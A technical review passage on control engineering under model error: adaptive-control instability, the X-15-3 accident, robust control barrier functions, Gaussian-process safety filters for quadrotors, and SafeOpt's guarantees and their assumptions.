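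Even a disturbance that slowly fades to zero can drive an adaptive controller's gain to infinity. Nguyen constructs one in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*. After 5,000 units of time in this example, the plant's state has fallen to 0.03 while the gain has reached −188. The large gain does no harm there because the plant has no unmodeled dynamics, but it would make the loop very sensitive to a small delay.

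### What the reference can teach the controller

The 1982 paper concluded that none of the adaptive algorithms it considered could be used with confidence in practice. The 1985 journal version was more cautious and raised the question of how working adaptive systems differed from the theoretical ones. In a commentary printed with it, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström said he thought that infinite gain did not capture every aspect of the problem, and attributed the instability to the constant reference signal.

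A constant reference contains too little information to determine two gains. In the example, the output settles at the right value whenever k_y + k_r = ½. The ideal gains satisfy this equation, but so do −10 and 10.5. Tracking therefore doesn't determine where on this line the gains lie, and a small disturbance can push them along it until the hidden dynamics matter. The simulations began almost exactly on the line, with gains of −0.65 and 1.14, which add up to 0.49.

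A sine-wave reference determines two gains, because the plant must match the model in both amplitude and phase. A reference with enough information to determine all the gains is called persistently exciting. Åström argued that the difficulties disappear if the reference is a sine wave of low enough frequency and is strong enough to overcome high-frequency inputs and noise.

Rohrs and colleagues agreed that excitation might solve some of the problems but warned against expecting it to solve them all. The wave 1.85 sin 16.1t meets the usual definition of sufficient excitation, yet it destabilised the system. The excitation must therefore be at low frequencies and outweigh the disturbances, so the designer again needs to know roughly how large they are. Even then, the system may tolerate only extremely small disturbances. Deliberate excitation also shakes the plant, which passengers in an aircraft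 would notice.

Åström also suggested monitoring the excitation and switching off adaptation when the excitation is too weak, following the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data". The designer then doesn't have to predict the reference. Åström's commentary praised Rohrs for challenging "the adaptive establishment", and the two wrote *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (1985) with Stein.

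Twenty years later, Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, still considered practitioners' distrust of adaptive control warranted. The review describes Rohrs's counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, and lists it among several failures whose causes were not immediately apparent. Others include the unpredictable instability of the MIT rule, an adaptation law from the 1950s, and bursting, in which a system that has behaved well for a long time suddenly oscillates and then recovers. In bursting, the gains drift while little is happening until the loop becomes unstable. The resulting oscillation provides enough information to correct the gains, and then the drift starts again. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, describes a simple way for bursting to occur in a wide class of algorithms when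 excitation is insufficient, and derives a limit on their worst-case performance.

Anderson also emphasises that a model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. The model 2/(s + 1) describes the simulated plant well while the feedback is weak, but omits the dynamics that matter most when κ is 17. An adaptive controller can therefore choose new gains using a model that is valid at the current gains but not at the new ones.

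### Dead zones, leakage and projection

Engineers also changed the adaptation law itself. With a dead zone, the controller stops adapting whenever the error is below a threshold, because such a small error may be due to disturbances alone. If the threshold is 0.1 in the example above, a constant disturbance of 3 raises κ only to 14.5, where the measured error reaches the threshold and adaptation stops. But a disturbance above 3.5 still raises κ past 17. The designer must therefore know a bound on the disturbance and accept that the controller will not correct errors below the threshold.

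Leakage, also called σ-modification, continually pulls the gains towards zero or another chosen value. In the example, the adaptation law becomes

κ′ = d²/(1 + 2κ)² − σκ.

With σ = 0.01 and d = 3, the drift stops at κ = 5.8. The same σ keeps κ below 17 for any constant disturbance up to about 14. Leakage also pulls the gains away from their ideal values when there is no disturbance, so the plant no longer tracks the model perfectly. A variant called e-modification reduces this pull as the error shrinks.

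Projection stops the gains at the edge of a region the designer chooses in advance. If κ cannot exceed 10, no constant disturbance, however large, can make it drift far enough to destabilize this loop. The designer no longer needs a bound on the disturbance but must know that 10 is a safe limit. The true limit of 17 depends on dynamics the model omits. The region must also contain gains that work. In a plant that varies widely, a region broad enough to contain good gains for one condition may contain dangerous gains for another.

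### Later proofs and their conditions

Projection made it possible to prove stability for plants with unmodelled dynamics. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues observed in 2011 that earlier results of this kind restricted the plant's starting state, so the theory fell short of what flight control needs. Their proof covers every starting state. Projection keeps the gains bounded regardless of the errors, so they can analyse the rest of the system as linear with time-varying coefficients.

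The proof requires sensors that measure every state variable in the model, and a known region that contains the ideal gains. It also limits the unmodelled dynamics, which must be stable and weak enough that

4 × β_m × β_η × θ_max × λ_max < 1.

Here β_m and β_η measure how strongly the modelled and unmodelled parts respond to their inputs relative to how quickly they settle, θ_max is the largest feedback gain that the projection allows, and λ_max is the largest possible actuator strength. Doubling θ_max therefore halves the permitted β_η, so allowing for more uncertainty about the right gains reduces how much uncertainty about the omitted dynamics the designer can tolerate.

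The proof guarantees that all signals stay bounded, but not that the plant follows the model. Matsutani and colleagues extend it to time delays by treating a delay as unmodelled dynamics. They acknowledge that their condition then essentially requires the plant to be stable without control. This excludes unstable aircraft, for which such a guarantee would be especially valuable.

Nguyen applies a different repair, the optimal control modification, to the simulated plant of Rohrs and colleagues. It subtracts a term from the adaptation law, whose strength is set by a parameter ν. As adaptation becomes very fast, the controller approaches a fixed linear one, so engineers can calculate its margins by ordinary methods. By this calculation, the plant is stable when ν exceeds 0.117, and ν = 0.426 gives a phase margin of 45°. Leakage and e-modification can also stabilise this plant, but engineers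 have to find their parameters by trial and error.

This approach has two drawbacks. The first is that the output can settle away from the reference. With ν = 0.426, a constant reference of 1 produces an output of only 0.90. In another of Nguyen's examples, a delay of 0.002 seconds destabilises the standard adaptive controller, while the modified one tolerates 0.28 seconds but settles at 1.5 when the reference is 1. The second drawback is that the calculation uses the full formula for the plant, including the factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229). An engineer who knew that factor would have included it in the model, so the calculation helps explain the counterexample but is less useful for a plant whose fast dynamics are unknown.

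### The X-15-3 accident

Papers on robust adaptive control, including Nguyen's, often cite the loss of an X-15 as motivation. The X-15 was an American rocket-powered research aircraft, and the third one built, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. On 15 November 1967, X-15-3 went out of control and broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

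The MH-96 was older than the stability proofs. It compared the aircraft's rotation with a reference model but, unlike the controllers the proofs cover, did not estimate the gains needed to match that model. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised its gain until the system began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. The aircraft therefore responded in nearly the same way across very different flight conditions, and the designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data.

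The MH-96 flew 65 times and proved highly reliable, but NASA recorded two weaknesses. Pilot commands and stray signals could reduce the gain at the wrong moment. The gain could also rise above its critical value, and when it did, mechanical nonlinearities and electrical saturation made the aircraft's motions diverge.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the accident. An electrical disturbance at 85,000 feet slightly degraded control. The aircraft's heading then drifted, and at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet it was pointing 15° to the right of its path. It entered a spin at Mach 5, and Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet. The MH-96 then began to oscillate and prevented further recovery, and the aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet.

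The controller contributed to the accident, but NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces its start to an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment, which spread to the guidance, navigation and control electronics. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) find that failures in the electrical power, flight control and instruments also affected the pilot's decisions, and that oversights in the design of the pilot-machine interface contributed.

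The accident therefore illustrates adaptation outside its design conditions rather than a certificate with a false assumption. Dydek and colleagues note that the MH-96 had no analytical proof of stability. Nobody had specified a set of disturbances for which it was guaranteed to work, so the electrical fault did not invalidate any such guarantee.

Dydek and colleagues also ask whether a modern controller with a stability proof would have saved the aircraft. They simulate the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface, 80 seconds into a flight. The MH-96 loses control, while their adaptive controller, which allows for weakened and saturated actuators, completes the flight. They conclude that all of the programme's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

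That is more than the simulation can support. The 80% loss is their guess at the effect of the fault, and it is the kind of failure their controller was designed to handle. The simulated MH-96 flight reproduced neither the excessive wing rocking before the real drift nor the recovery from the spin. A simple automatic controller also replaced the pilot, so the simulation could not include a pilot misled by faulty instruments.

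## Robot safety filters when the disturbance exceeds its bound

Engineers can certify a safety filter that overrides a robot's main controller near danger, rather than certifying the controller itself. The main controller can then be anything, even a program that is still learning to fly, because the certificate covers only the filter. The certificate still depends on a disturbance model, but control engineers have worked out in some detail what such a filter guarantees when that model is wrong.

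### The barrier condition

Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that the filter computes from the robot's state. The designer chooses h so that it is at least 0 in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter then enforces

h′ ≥ −αh,

where h′ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. Deep inside the safe region h may fall quickly, but at the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h can shrink towards 0 but never pass it. At each moment the filter looks at the commands that satisfy the condition and picks the one closest to what the main controller asked for.

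*Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses an example that can describe a vehicle approaching an obstacle. Let x₁ be the gap in metres, x₂ the speed in metres per second and u the acceleration, which the controller sets directly. Take h = x₁ − x₂, so the vehicle is safe while the gap is at least the distance it would travel in one second at its current speed. The gap shrinks at the rate x₂ and the speed grows at the rate u, so h′ = −x₂ − u. With α = 1, the condition becomes u ≤ x₁ − 2x₂. At a gap of 10 metres, the filter permits an acceleration of up to 2 m/s² if the speed is 4 m/s, but requires braking of at least 2 m/s² if the speed is 6 m/s.

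Nothing in this condition allows for disturbances, and Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, show how badly that can turn out. Their system is

x′ = −x + x²u,

and it is safe while x is at most 2. With u = 0 the state never rises above 2 if it starts below it, so a controller that does nothing passes the barrier test. Now add a constant disturbance of 1 to the input and start at x = 2. The state grows without limit, and in fact reaches infinity after 0.69 units of time. A constant disturbance just below 0.5 can't push the state out of the safe region from any starting point inside it. Just above 0.5, a start at the edge ends in the same explosion.

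### Input-to-state safety

The repair is an extra term in the command that pushes h upwards. Let b be the amount by which one unit of input raises h′. A disturbance of size at most δ that adds to the command can lower h′ by up to |b|δ. The extra term is b/ε, where the designer chooses ε, and it raises h′ by b²/ε. Together these give

h′ ≥ −αh + b²/ε − |b|δ.

Completing the square turns the last two terms into

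(|b|/√ε − √ε·δ/2)² − εδ²/4.

The squared part is never negative, so h′ ≥ −αh − εδ²/4. When h drops to −εδ²/(4α), the right-hand side is zero and h cannot fall further. The disturbance may push the robot out of the safe region, but the robot stays within a somewhat larger region. Control engineers call this property input-to-state safety.

With ε = α = 1, a disturbance of 0.2 can push h no lower than −0.01, and a disturbance of 0.4 no lower than −0.04. Doubling the disturbance quadruples the possible violation, so small disturbances allow only very small violations, but a disturbance of 4 allows h to reach −4. The designer can build the controller without knowing δ, but needs δ to calculate how far outside the safe set the robot can go.

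The floor is a worst case over every value of b. For δ = 0.2, the worst value is |b| = 0.1, where the extra term raises h′ by 0.01 and the disturbance lowers it by 0.02. Real systems often do much better than the floor. In the example by Kolathaya and Ames, the extra term is −x², and the repaired system keeps x at or below 2 for any disturbance up to 4.5, nine times the old limit. Under a constant disturbance of 6, x leaves the safe region but settles at 2.36.

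Extra braking makes the vehicle more cautious. Alan and colleagues start from a controller, u = x₁ − 2x₂ − 1, that keeps the undisturbed vehicle safe and brings it to rest 1 metre from the obstacle. Under a disturbance of 3 sin t, the vehicle repeatedly leaves the safe region. The table shows the effect of extra braking on this system, with α = 1.

| Extra braking, 1/ε | Guaranteed floor of h | Lowest h under 3 sin t, once settled | Resting gap without disturbance |
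|---|---|---|---|
| none | none from the theorem | −1.1 | 1 m |
| 1 | −2.25 | −0.1 | 2 m |
| 10 | −0.225 | 8.9 | 11 m |

Braking of 10 keeps the vehicle safe but stops it 11 metres from the obstacle, 10 metres short of its destination. Alan and colleagues therefore let ε vary with h, so that the extra term is strong near the edge of the safe set and weaker further inside. They prove that the same kind of guarantee holds as long as ε never decreases as h increases, and they apply the method to cruise control for a heavy truck.

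A negative floor still permits a safety violation. Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions*, note that even small violations may be unacceptable in safety-critical applications, and they prefer to guard against every disturbance in a bounded set. A designer could instead move the edge inwards by εδ²/(4α), so that the enlarged region coincides with the truly safe one. But this margin depends on δ, so the designer again needs a bound on the disturbance.

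### What graceful degradation needs

The calculation works because b²/ε grows faster than |b|δ. This requires the disturbance to enter through the actuators, so that the same b appears in both terms. A disturbance that enters another way lowers h′ by a different amount, cδ, and b²/ε need not grow when c does. If c stays small, the safety violation is limited to about cδ/α. If c grows as the state moves outwards, h may fall without limit, however small δ is.

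The actuators also need spare force. The repaired controller of Kolathaya and Ames applies an input of −4 at the edge of the safe region, whether or not there is a disturbance. If the actuator can deliver only 0.3 in either direction, it cancels at most 0.3 of the disturbance. A system that starts at the edge then stays safe under a constant disturbance of up to 0.8. Above 0.8 its state diverges, as it did with the original controller above a slightly lower threshold.

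Roboticists nevertheless use input-to-state safety to cover errors in the model itself. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) place an input-to-state safety filter between two layers of a humanoid's controller. The upper layer plans joint velocities, and the filter adjusts them as if the robot would follow them exactly. The lower layer computes the torques, accounting for balance and foot contact. The designers treat the difference between planned and actual motion as an input disturbance and tune the filter conservatively to absorb it. They report better safety margins under model mismatch, and reliable operation on a real robot while it walked, followed a human operator and balanced on one leg.

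The guarantee requires that difference to stay bounded, but a tracking error depends on the commands and on the robot's own motion, as with the worn steering in the lane example. The experiments are good evidence that the error stayed small in those tasks, though they cannot show that it would stay small in a fall.

### Barriers that need no disturbance bound

Several recent designs promise strict safety without any bound on the disturbance. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function*, strengthen the barrier condition to

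h′ ≥ −αh + β/h,

where β is another positive constant. The new term grows without limit as h approaches 0, so close enough to the edge it outweighs any disturbance of finite size. If the disturbance can lower h′ by at most D, a state that starts far enough inside never falls below

h = (√(D² + 4αβ) − D)/(2α).

With α = 1 and β = 2, the values used in a simulation, this is 0.56 for D = 3 and 0.07 for D = 30. It is positive for every D, and the designer does not need to know D.

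But the actuators have to supply an extra push of 30 to hold h at 0.07 against a D of 30, and the theorem places no limit on the command. It assumes actuators stronger than the disturbance instead of a known bound on it. It also assumes that the disturbance has some finite bound and that the robot starts strictly inside the safe region. The cruise-control simulation did limit the actuators, with braking capped at 0.3 times gravity, or about 2.9 m/s². The disturbance never exceeded 1.3 m/s², so the test shows that the filter can handle a disturbance less than half as strong as the brakes.

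If the robot crosses the edge, h becomes negative and the term β/h changes sign. At h = −0.1, the condition applied literally would let h fall at a rate of almost 20, so the filter would stop protecting the robot once it was outside. In theory h never reaches 0, but a real controller updates its command at intervals, and a gust could carry the robot over the edge between two updates. Wang, Guo and colleagues offer a practical version that replaces 1/h with 1/(h + σ), where σ is a small constant. The extra push can then never exceed β/σ, which has to be larger than D. They acknowledge that choosing σ still requires an upper bound on the disturbance.

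Wang, Xiao and Zhang (2025), in *Disturbance Rejection Control Barrier Functions*, extend the reciprocal idea to disturbances that do not enter through the actuators. In their example, a car must stay at least 10 metres behind another. Its engine and brakes change its speed, but a disturbance can change the gap directly. The standard method differentiates the gap twice to find how braking affects it. This introduces the disturbance's rate of change, which may not exist if the disturbance is erratic. They avoid this by subtracting an allowance for the disturbance at each stage. One version of their filter calculates the allowance from a known bound, and the other uses a reciprocal term. In a simulation with random disturbances, both versions kept the gap at 10 metres or more, while an ordinary filter let it shrink below that.

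The reciprocal version still assumes unlimited inputs and a start strictly inside, and it is undefined at the edge and beyond. The version with a known bound is defined everywhere and brings a car that starts outside back in. The designer must also choose the strength of the reciprocal term, and a sensible choice still depends on the disturbances they expect. The filter was more cautious than the one that used the true bound when the strength was 100, and less cautious when it was 1. A weaker term lets the car get closer to the edge, where the required force rises more steeply.

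Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, address a different gap in the theory, which is that the filter calculates h from an estimate of the state and the estimate may be wrong. Their condition requires h′ to exceed −αh by γ₁|b| + γ₂b². The squared part does the work of the earlier b²/ε. The linear part cancels disturbances at the actuators up to a size of γ₁ completely, and beyond that the floor is

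−(δ − γ₁)²/(4αγ₂).

With γ₁ = 0.2 and α = γ₂ = 1, a disturbance of 0.2 can no longer push h below zero, and one of 0.4 can push it to −0.01 rather than −0.04.

An error in the estimate produces a wrong command, which the proof treats as a disturbance at the actuators. Its size depends on how sharply the command changes with the state. Raising γ₁ and γ₂ strengthens the filter but also makes it more sensitive, so past some point a stronger filter tolerates only smaller estimation errors. Nanayakkara and colleagues recommend starting with small values and increasing them gradually. The filter can be built without a bound on the error, but the bound is needed to determine whether the guarantee covers the original region or an enlarged one, and how large the enlarged region is. The filter is certain to exist only if the actuators are unlimited, and the guarantee for estimation errors holds only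 within a limited region and up to some maximum error.

In their simulations, a robot drives along a corridor while its state estimate always places it further from the wall than it is. An ordinary barrier filter lets the robot leave the corridor at errors as small as 0.1, while the filters with both terms keep it inside up to a much larger error. But with γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and an error of 0.1, the robot stays near the middle of the corridor instead of following its intended path.

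### Safety as a game

All these filters react to the robot's state without checking whether the disturbance fits the model. The quadrotor of Fisac and colleagues, which hit the ground when a fan disturbed it, could also fly with a filter that makes this check. This filter's certificate comes from a game between the controller and the disturbance.

For each state, let V be the vehicle's smallest future clearance from danger under the best control and the worst-case disturbance. The safe set contains every state where V is at least 0. Solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, a partial differential equation, on a grid of states gives both V and the best safety action in each state. The learning controller can take any action while V is positive, and the safety action takes over when V reaches 0.

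For a quadrotor falling towards the floor, V has a simple meaning. Suppose that full thrust slows the fall at 6 m/s² and that the disturbance can take away at most 2. In the worst case the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², so from a speed of v it needs v²/8 metres to stop. V is the height at which it would stop:

V = height − v²/8.

At a height of 1 metre and a speed of 2 m/s, V is 0.5. If the disturbance actually takes away 3, the vehicle needs 0.67 metres to stop from that speed. A filter that waits until V = 0 acts at a height of 0.5 metres, so the vehicle hits the floor. A filter that acts at V = 0.5 stops it 0.33 metres above the floor, even though the disturbance exceeds its bound throughout.

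Fisac and colleagues showed that the disturbance bound only has to hold on the edge of a single invariant set. Earlier work generally assumed that it held everywhere, or at least throughout the permitted region. The game provides many such edges. Each is a level set of V, meaning all the states that share one value of V, such as 0.5. Because the state changes continuously, a vehicle that starts with V above 0.5 must pass through V = 0.5 to get below it. There, the safety action keeps V from falling as long as the disturbance is within its bound. The vehicle therefore never reaches states with lower V, so the bound doesn't have to hold in them.

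In the falling example, every state with V = 0.5 has a height of at least 0.5 metres. If strong wind blows only below that height, the original certificate is wrong, but the vehicle can still stay safe forever by keeping V at or above 0.5. V does not need to be recomputed, because one solution contains a family of nested safe sets. A certificate can therefore still be useful when its disturbance model is partly wrong.

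The theorem does not identify a level on which the bound holds, or show that there is one. A level set also includes fast falls from a great height, which the vehicle may never have undergone. Measurements from ordinary flight give little information about the disturbance during such falls.

### Learning the disturbance

The vehicle estimates the disturbance from the difference between its measured acceleration and the acceleration the model predicts. It fits these differences with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from scattered measurements. The method treats the function as random and assumes that its values at any finite set of states follow a joint normal (bell-curve) distribution. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two states are correlated, and the correlation weakens as the states get farther apart. The method gives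 a best estimate and a standard deviation at every state, including states the vehicle has not visited.

Suppose that before any flight the disturbance at each height has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 m/s², and that the kernel has a length scale of 0.5 metres. The vehicle measures a disturbance of 0.5 m/s² at a height of 1 metre, with a standard error of 0.1. The 95% range at that height shrinks from about ±2 to between 0.3 and 0.7. The range is −1.3 to 1.9 half a metre higher or lower, and has hardly changed 1.5 metres away. Fisac and colleagues use these 95% ranges as the disturbance bound when they calculate V, so the bound is tight only where the vehicle has flown.

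This replaces a guessed bound with a guessed kernel. Nobody can check the kernel's constants directly; they are the ones that best fit the data so far. A bigger problem is that, while the constants stay fixed, the width of the range depends on where the vehicle took its measurements and not on the measured values. In the example, a reading of 5 m/s² would have given a range just as narrow, from about 4.8 to 5.1, even though the model had given such a value almost no probability. Refitting the constants would correct this, but it takes too long to do after every measurement.

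The 95% also applies to each state separately, while the theorem needs the bound to hold along a whole level. If 25 points on a level were independent, they would all lie within their ranges only 28% of the time. Neighbouring points are closely related, so the true probability is higher, but finding it requires a further calculation.

### Checking the model in flight

The vehicle therefore needs a check that works between updates of the bound. The most thorough of Fisac and colleagues' checks calculates the probability, given all measurements so far, that the bound holds everywhere on at least one level of V between 0 and its current value. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safety action takes over. The vehicle then stays safe forever with at least the threshold probability, if the Gaussian process is a fair description of the disturbance. But numerical methods could handle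 only about 25 points at once, which is very few for covering a whole family of levels.

The flights used a simpler check, which calculates the probability that the disturbance lies within its bound at the vehicle's current state. For example, a bound of ±2 m/s² might hold with 95% probability at first. If new measurements move the best estimate of the disturbance from 0 to 1 m/s² and leave the standard deviation unchanged, the probability drops to 83%. At an estimate of 1.5 m/s², it is 69%. A filter that intervenes when the probability falls below 80% would do so while the estimated disturbance was still well inside the bound.

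The safety action raises V as fast as the model allows, which usually takes the vehicle away from both the danger and the region where the model is failing. Once the probability recovers, the learning controller resumes. The guarantee is much weaker than the thorough check's. It is only that V has at least the calculated probability of not falling at this moment. A vehicle could in principle pass the check at every step and still reach a state from which no action can save it.

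### The quadrotor flights

The experiments used a room 2.8 metres high, with cameras to track the quadrotor's position. In the first, the learning controller started with all its weights at zero, so the quadrotor went straight into free fall. The filter applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. For a while the filter stepped in constantly, which slowed the learning. After about 40 seconds the controller climbed by itself, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following its target. The filter assumed a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction, and that bound held during this flight.

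In the second flight, the vehicle learned its own disturbance bound. After 10 seconds it had enough data for a first Gaussian process, and 2 seconds later it switched to the new safe set, which was too permissive. The measured disturbances soon approached the edge of the learned bound repeatedly, and the check kept the vehicle away from the floor. A second model, based on 20 seconds of data, gave a safe set larger than the smaller of the previous two and smaller than the other, and the check did not intervene again. The faulty assumption came from the learning method itself, which had too little data, and it showed up without a fan.

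The fan experiment used a lighter, more wind-sensitive quadrotor, with an initial disturbance bound of ±2 m/s². The quadrotor followed a slow up-and-down path, and relearning of the safe set was switched off, so only the simple check could respond to the fan. Without the check, the quadrotor repeatedly struck the ground, and did so again when its path led back into the disturbed air. When the check was on, it detected the mismatch near the floor, the safety controller took over, and the quadrotor stayed out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

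The theory did not ensure this result, because the simple check gives no lasting guarantee and the fan violated an assumption behind the Gaussian process. The process assumes that the disturbance depends only on the vehicle's height and vertical speed, but turning on a fan changes the disturbance at the same height. Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as a variable and giving recent measurements more weight, at least for conditions that change slowly.

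The layout of the experiment probably helped too. The fan's effect grew steadily as the vehicle descended, so the first anomalous measurements came while there was still room to stop. The formal argument also depends on the disturbance changing gradually from one state to the next. A filter of this kind would not detect a sudden downdraught just above the floor until it was too late to brake.

### Recomputing the safe set

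A vehicle that retreats from every unfamiliar disturbance may avoid places that are safe. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) repeated the fan experiment in simulation and also let the vehicle recalculate its safe set. The initial bound was ±0.3 m/s², but the wind averaged up to 3 m/s² near the floor. When the measured disturbance exceeded the bound, the vehicle retreated to a smaller set, a higher level of the old V, where the bound still appeared to hold. It waited there while it collected data and calculated a new V.

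The new solution showed that the wind was blowing upwards and helping keep the vehicle off the floor, so the vehicle could go back down. Because this wind would not have caused a crash, the simulation is a good test of recovering from excessive caution but a poor test of preventing a crash.

Speed matters because the vehicle can do little useful work while it waits. In the simulated fan test, calculating V from scratch took 2.43 seconds, while starting from the old solution on a coarse grid and then refining it took 0.71 seconds. Collecting the data and fitting the Gaussian process took most of the waiting time in both cases. The fan model has only two state variables, height and vertical speed. A fuller quadrotor model has ten, and a grid with 50 points per dimension would have about 10¹⁷ points. Herbert and colleagues split that model into three smaller ones and solved each separately,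 which reduced the calculation to two or three hours. Starting from the old solution on a coarse grid then cut the average update to 3.3 minutes.

For those 3.3 minutes, the vehicle's safety depends on the smaller set. In the simulation with the fuller model, the wind blew in one corner of the room, so the vehicle could wait elsewhere. If the wind had exceeded the bound throughout the room, the old certificate would not have held at any level.

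## SafeOpt and a bound that users cannot know

The quadrotor of Fisac and colleagues could retreat when its measurements stopped fitting the model, but many tuning tasks don't allow this. An engineer adjusting a controller's gains, or a doctor adjusting the electrical stimulation of a patient's spinal cord, learns how good a setting is only by trying it, and a bad setting may do immediate harm. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, studied how to find the best setting in few trials without ever trying one whose value falls below a threshold h. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, comes with a proof that it avoids such settings with high probability. Engineers have since used SafeOpt and its variants on quadrotors and walking robots.

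### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

Let f(x) be the unknown value of setting x. The user supplies at least one setting known to be safe and a Lipschitz constant L such that f differs by at most L·d between any two settings a distance d apart.

After each trial, SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to all the readings so far, as the quadrotor did. The fit gives a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). SafeOpt uses these to compute a confidence band from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x), and keeps only the part that lies inside every earlier band.

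The lower edge of the band determines the safe set. Suppose h = 0, L = 2, and the lower edge at a gain of 1 is 0.6. The value cannot fall below 0 within 0.3 of that gain, so all gains from 0.7 to 1.3 join the safe set.

SafeOpt then identifies two kinds of setting within the safe set. Expanders are settings where a trial might enlarge that set. For example, if the upper edge at a gain of 1.2 is 0.8, a trial there could show that gains up to 1.6 are safe. Maximisers are settings that might still be the best, because their upper edge is at least as high as every lower edge in the safe set. SafeOpt next tries the expander or maximiser with the widest band.

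Every trial is safe if L is correct and f lies inside the band at every setting and after every trial. The certificate therefore depends on β.

### What β contains

Unlike the quadrotor's certificate, SafeOpt's proof treats the unknown function as fixed, because a particular machine responds in only one way, and only the measurement noise is random. The band must then contain f with a probability of at least 1 − δ, whatever f is. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a formula that achieves this:

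β = ‖f‖ + (R/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)).

Here R limits the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes, I is the identity matrix, and K is the matrix of kernel values for the settings tried so far. A user can calculate the second term from these. For R = λ = δ = 0.01 and a kernel with variance 1, this term stays below 1.4 for the first 20 trials.

The first term, ‖f‖, is the norm of f in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions that the kernel generates. It measures how complicated f is relative to that kernel. *Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization* (2026) explains that a smaller norm means the function is smoother or more compatible with the kernel.

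If the kernel gives the values at two settings a correlation of ρ, a function that equals 1 at one setting and −1 at the other has a norm of at least √(2/(1 − ρ)). This is 1.4 for ρ = 0, 4.5 for ρ = 0.9 and 14 for ρ = 0.99. A function that equals 1 at both settings can have a norm of about 1 when ρ is 0.9. The norm is therefore large when f changes sharply between settings that the kernel treats as similar. The norm of f for a given machine also changes with the kernel an engineer chooses.

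Calculations like this give only lower limits on the norm, because a narrow dip in f between two measured settings can make the norm arbitrarily large without changing any reading. Knowing the range of f also gives only a lower limit, since for a kernel with variance 1 the norm is at least as large as the highest value of |f|.

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical expressions for the norm. For many kernels it is a kind of energy that weights rapid oscillations heavily, which helps intuition but doesn't give a number. They know of no practically relevant case where anyone has turned realistic prior knowledge into an upper bound. Proofs still rely on knowing the norm or a bound on it. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) assumes that the user knows the norm, and *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems*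 (2025) assumes a known upper bound.

### Guessed bands and guessed norms

Most users skip the formula and set β to a constant such as 2 or 3. Fiedler and colleagues found no earlier implementation of SafeOpt that did otherwise, and the 2026 review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* reports that constants remain the usual choice. The review adds that these constants often invalidate the guarantee but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour.

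To test the constant 2, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, defined for settings between −2 and 2. For each function, they drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings and checked whether the band contained the whole function. On average, the band missed some part of the function in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the band must have failed almost always for some functions and rarely for others.

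That figure probably overstates the danger. All the readings came from settings between 0 and 1. Far from them, the band is 0 ± 2, which a function with a norm of 10 can easily leave. But SafeOpt works outwards from settings it has tried, so it may never reach those distant settings. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times per function. In the table, B is the norm bound they put into the formula, and the last row shows their own algorithm, LoSBO. The final score is the value of the setting that looked best at the end, as a share of the distance from the threshold to the true maximum.

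| Version | Runs that never started | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 77% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 91% |

With B = 2.5, the rate of unsafe runs, averaged across functions, is still below the 1% that the chosen δ allows. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, which matters to someone tuning a single machine. On the worst function, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs (about 13%) included an unsafe trial.

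A high bound is safe but can stop the search. With R = λ = δ = 0.01, the standard deviation at the starting point is about 0.1 after one reading. The lower edge of the band is about 1 below the reading for B = 10 and about 2 below for B = 20. SafeOpt can't add any setting until that edge rises above the threshold. In an example from *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), a bound five times the true norm left the algorithm no setting to try.

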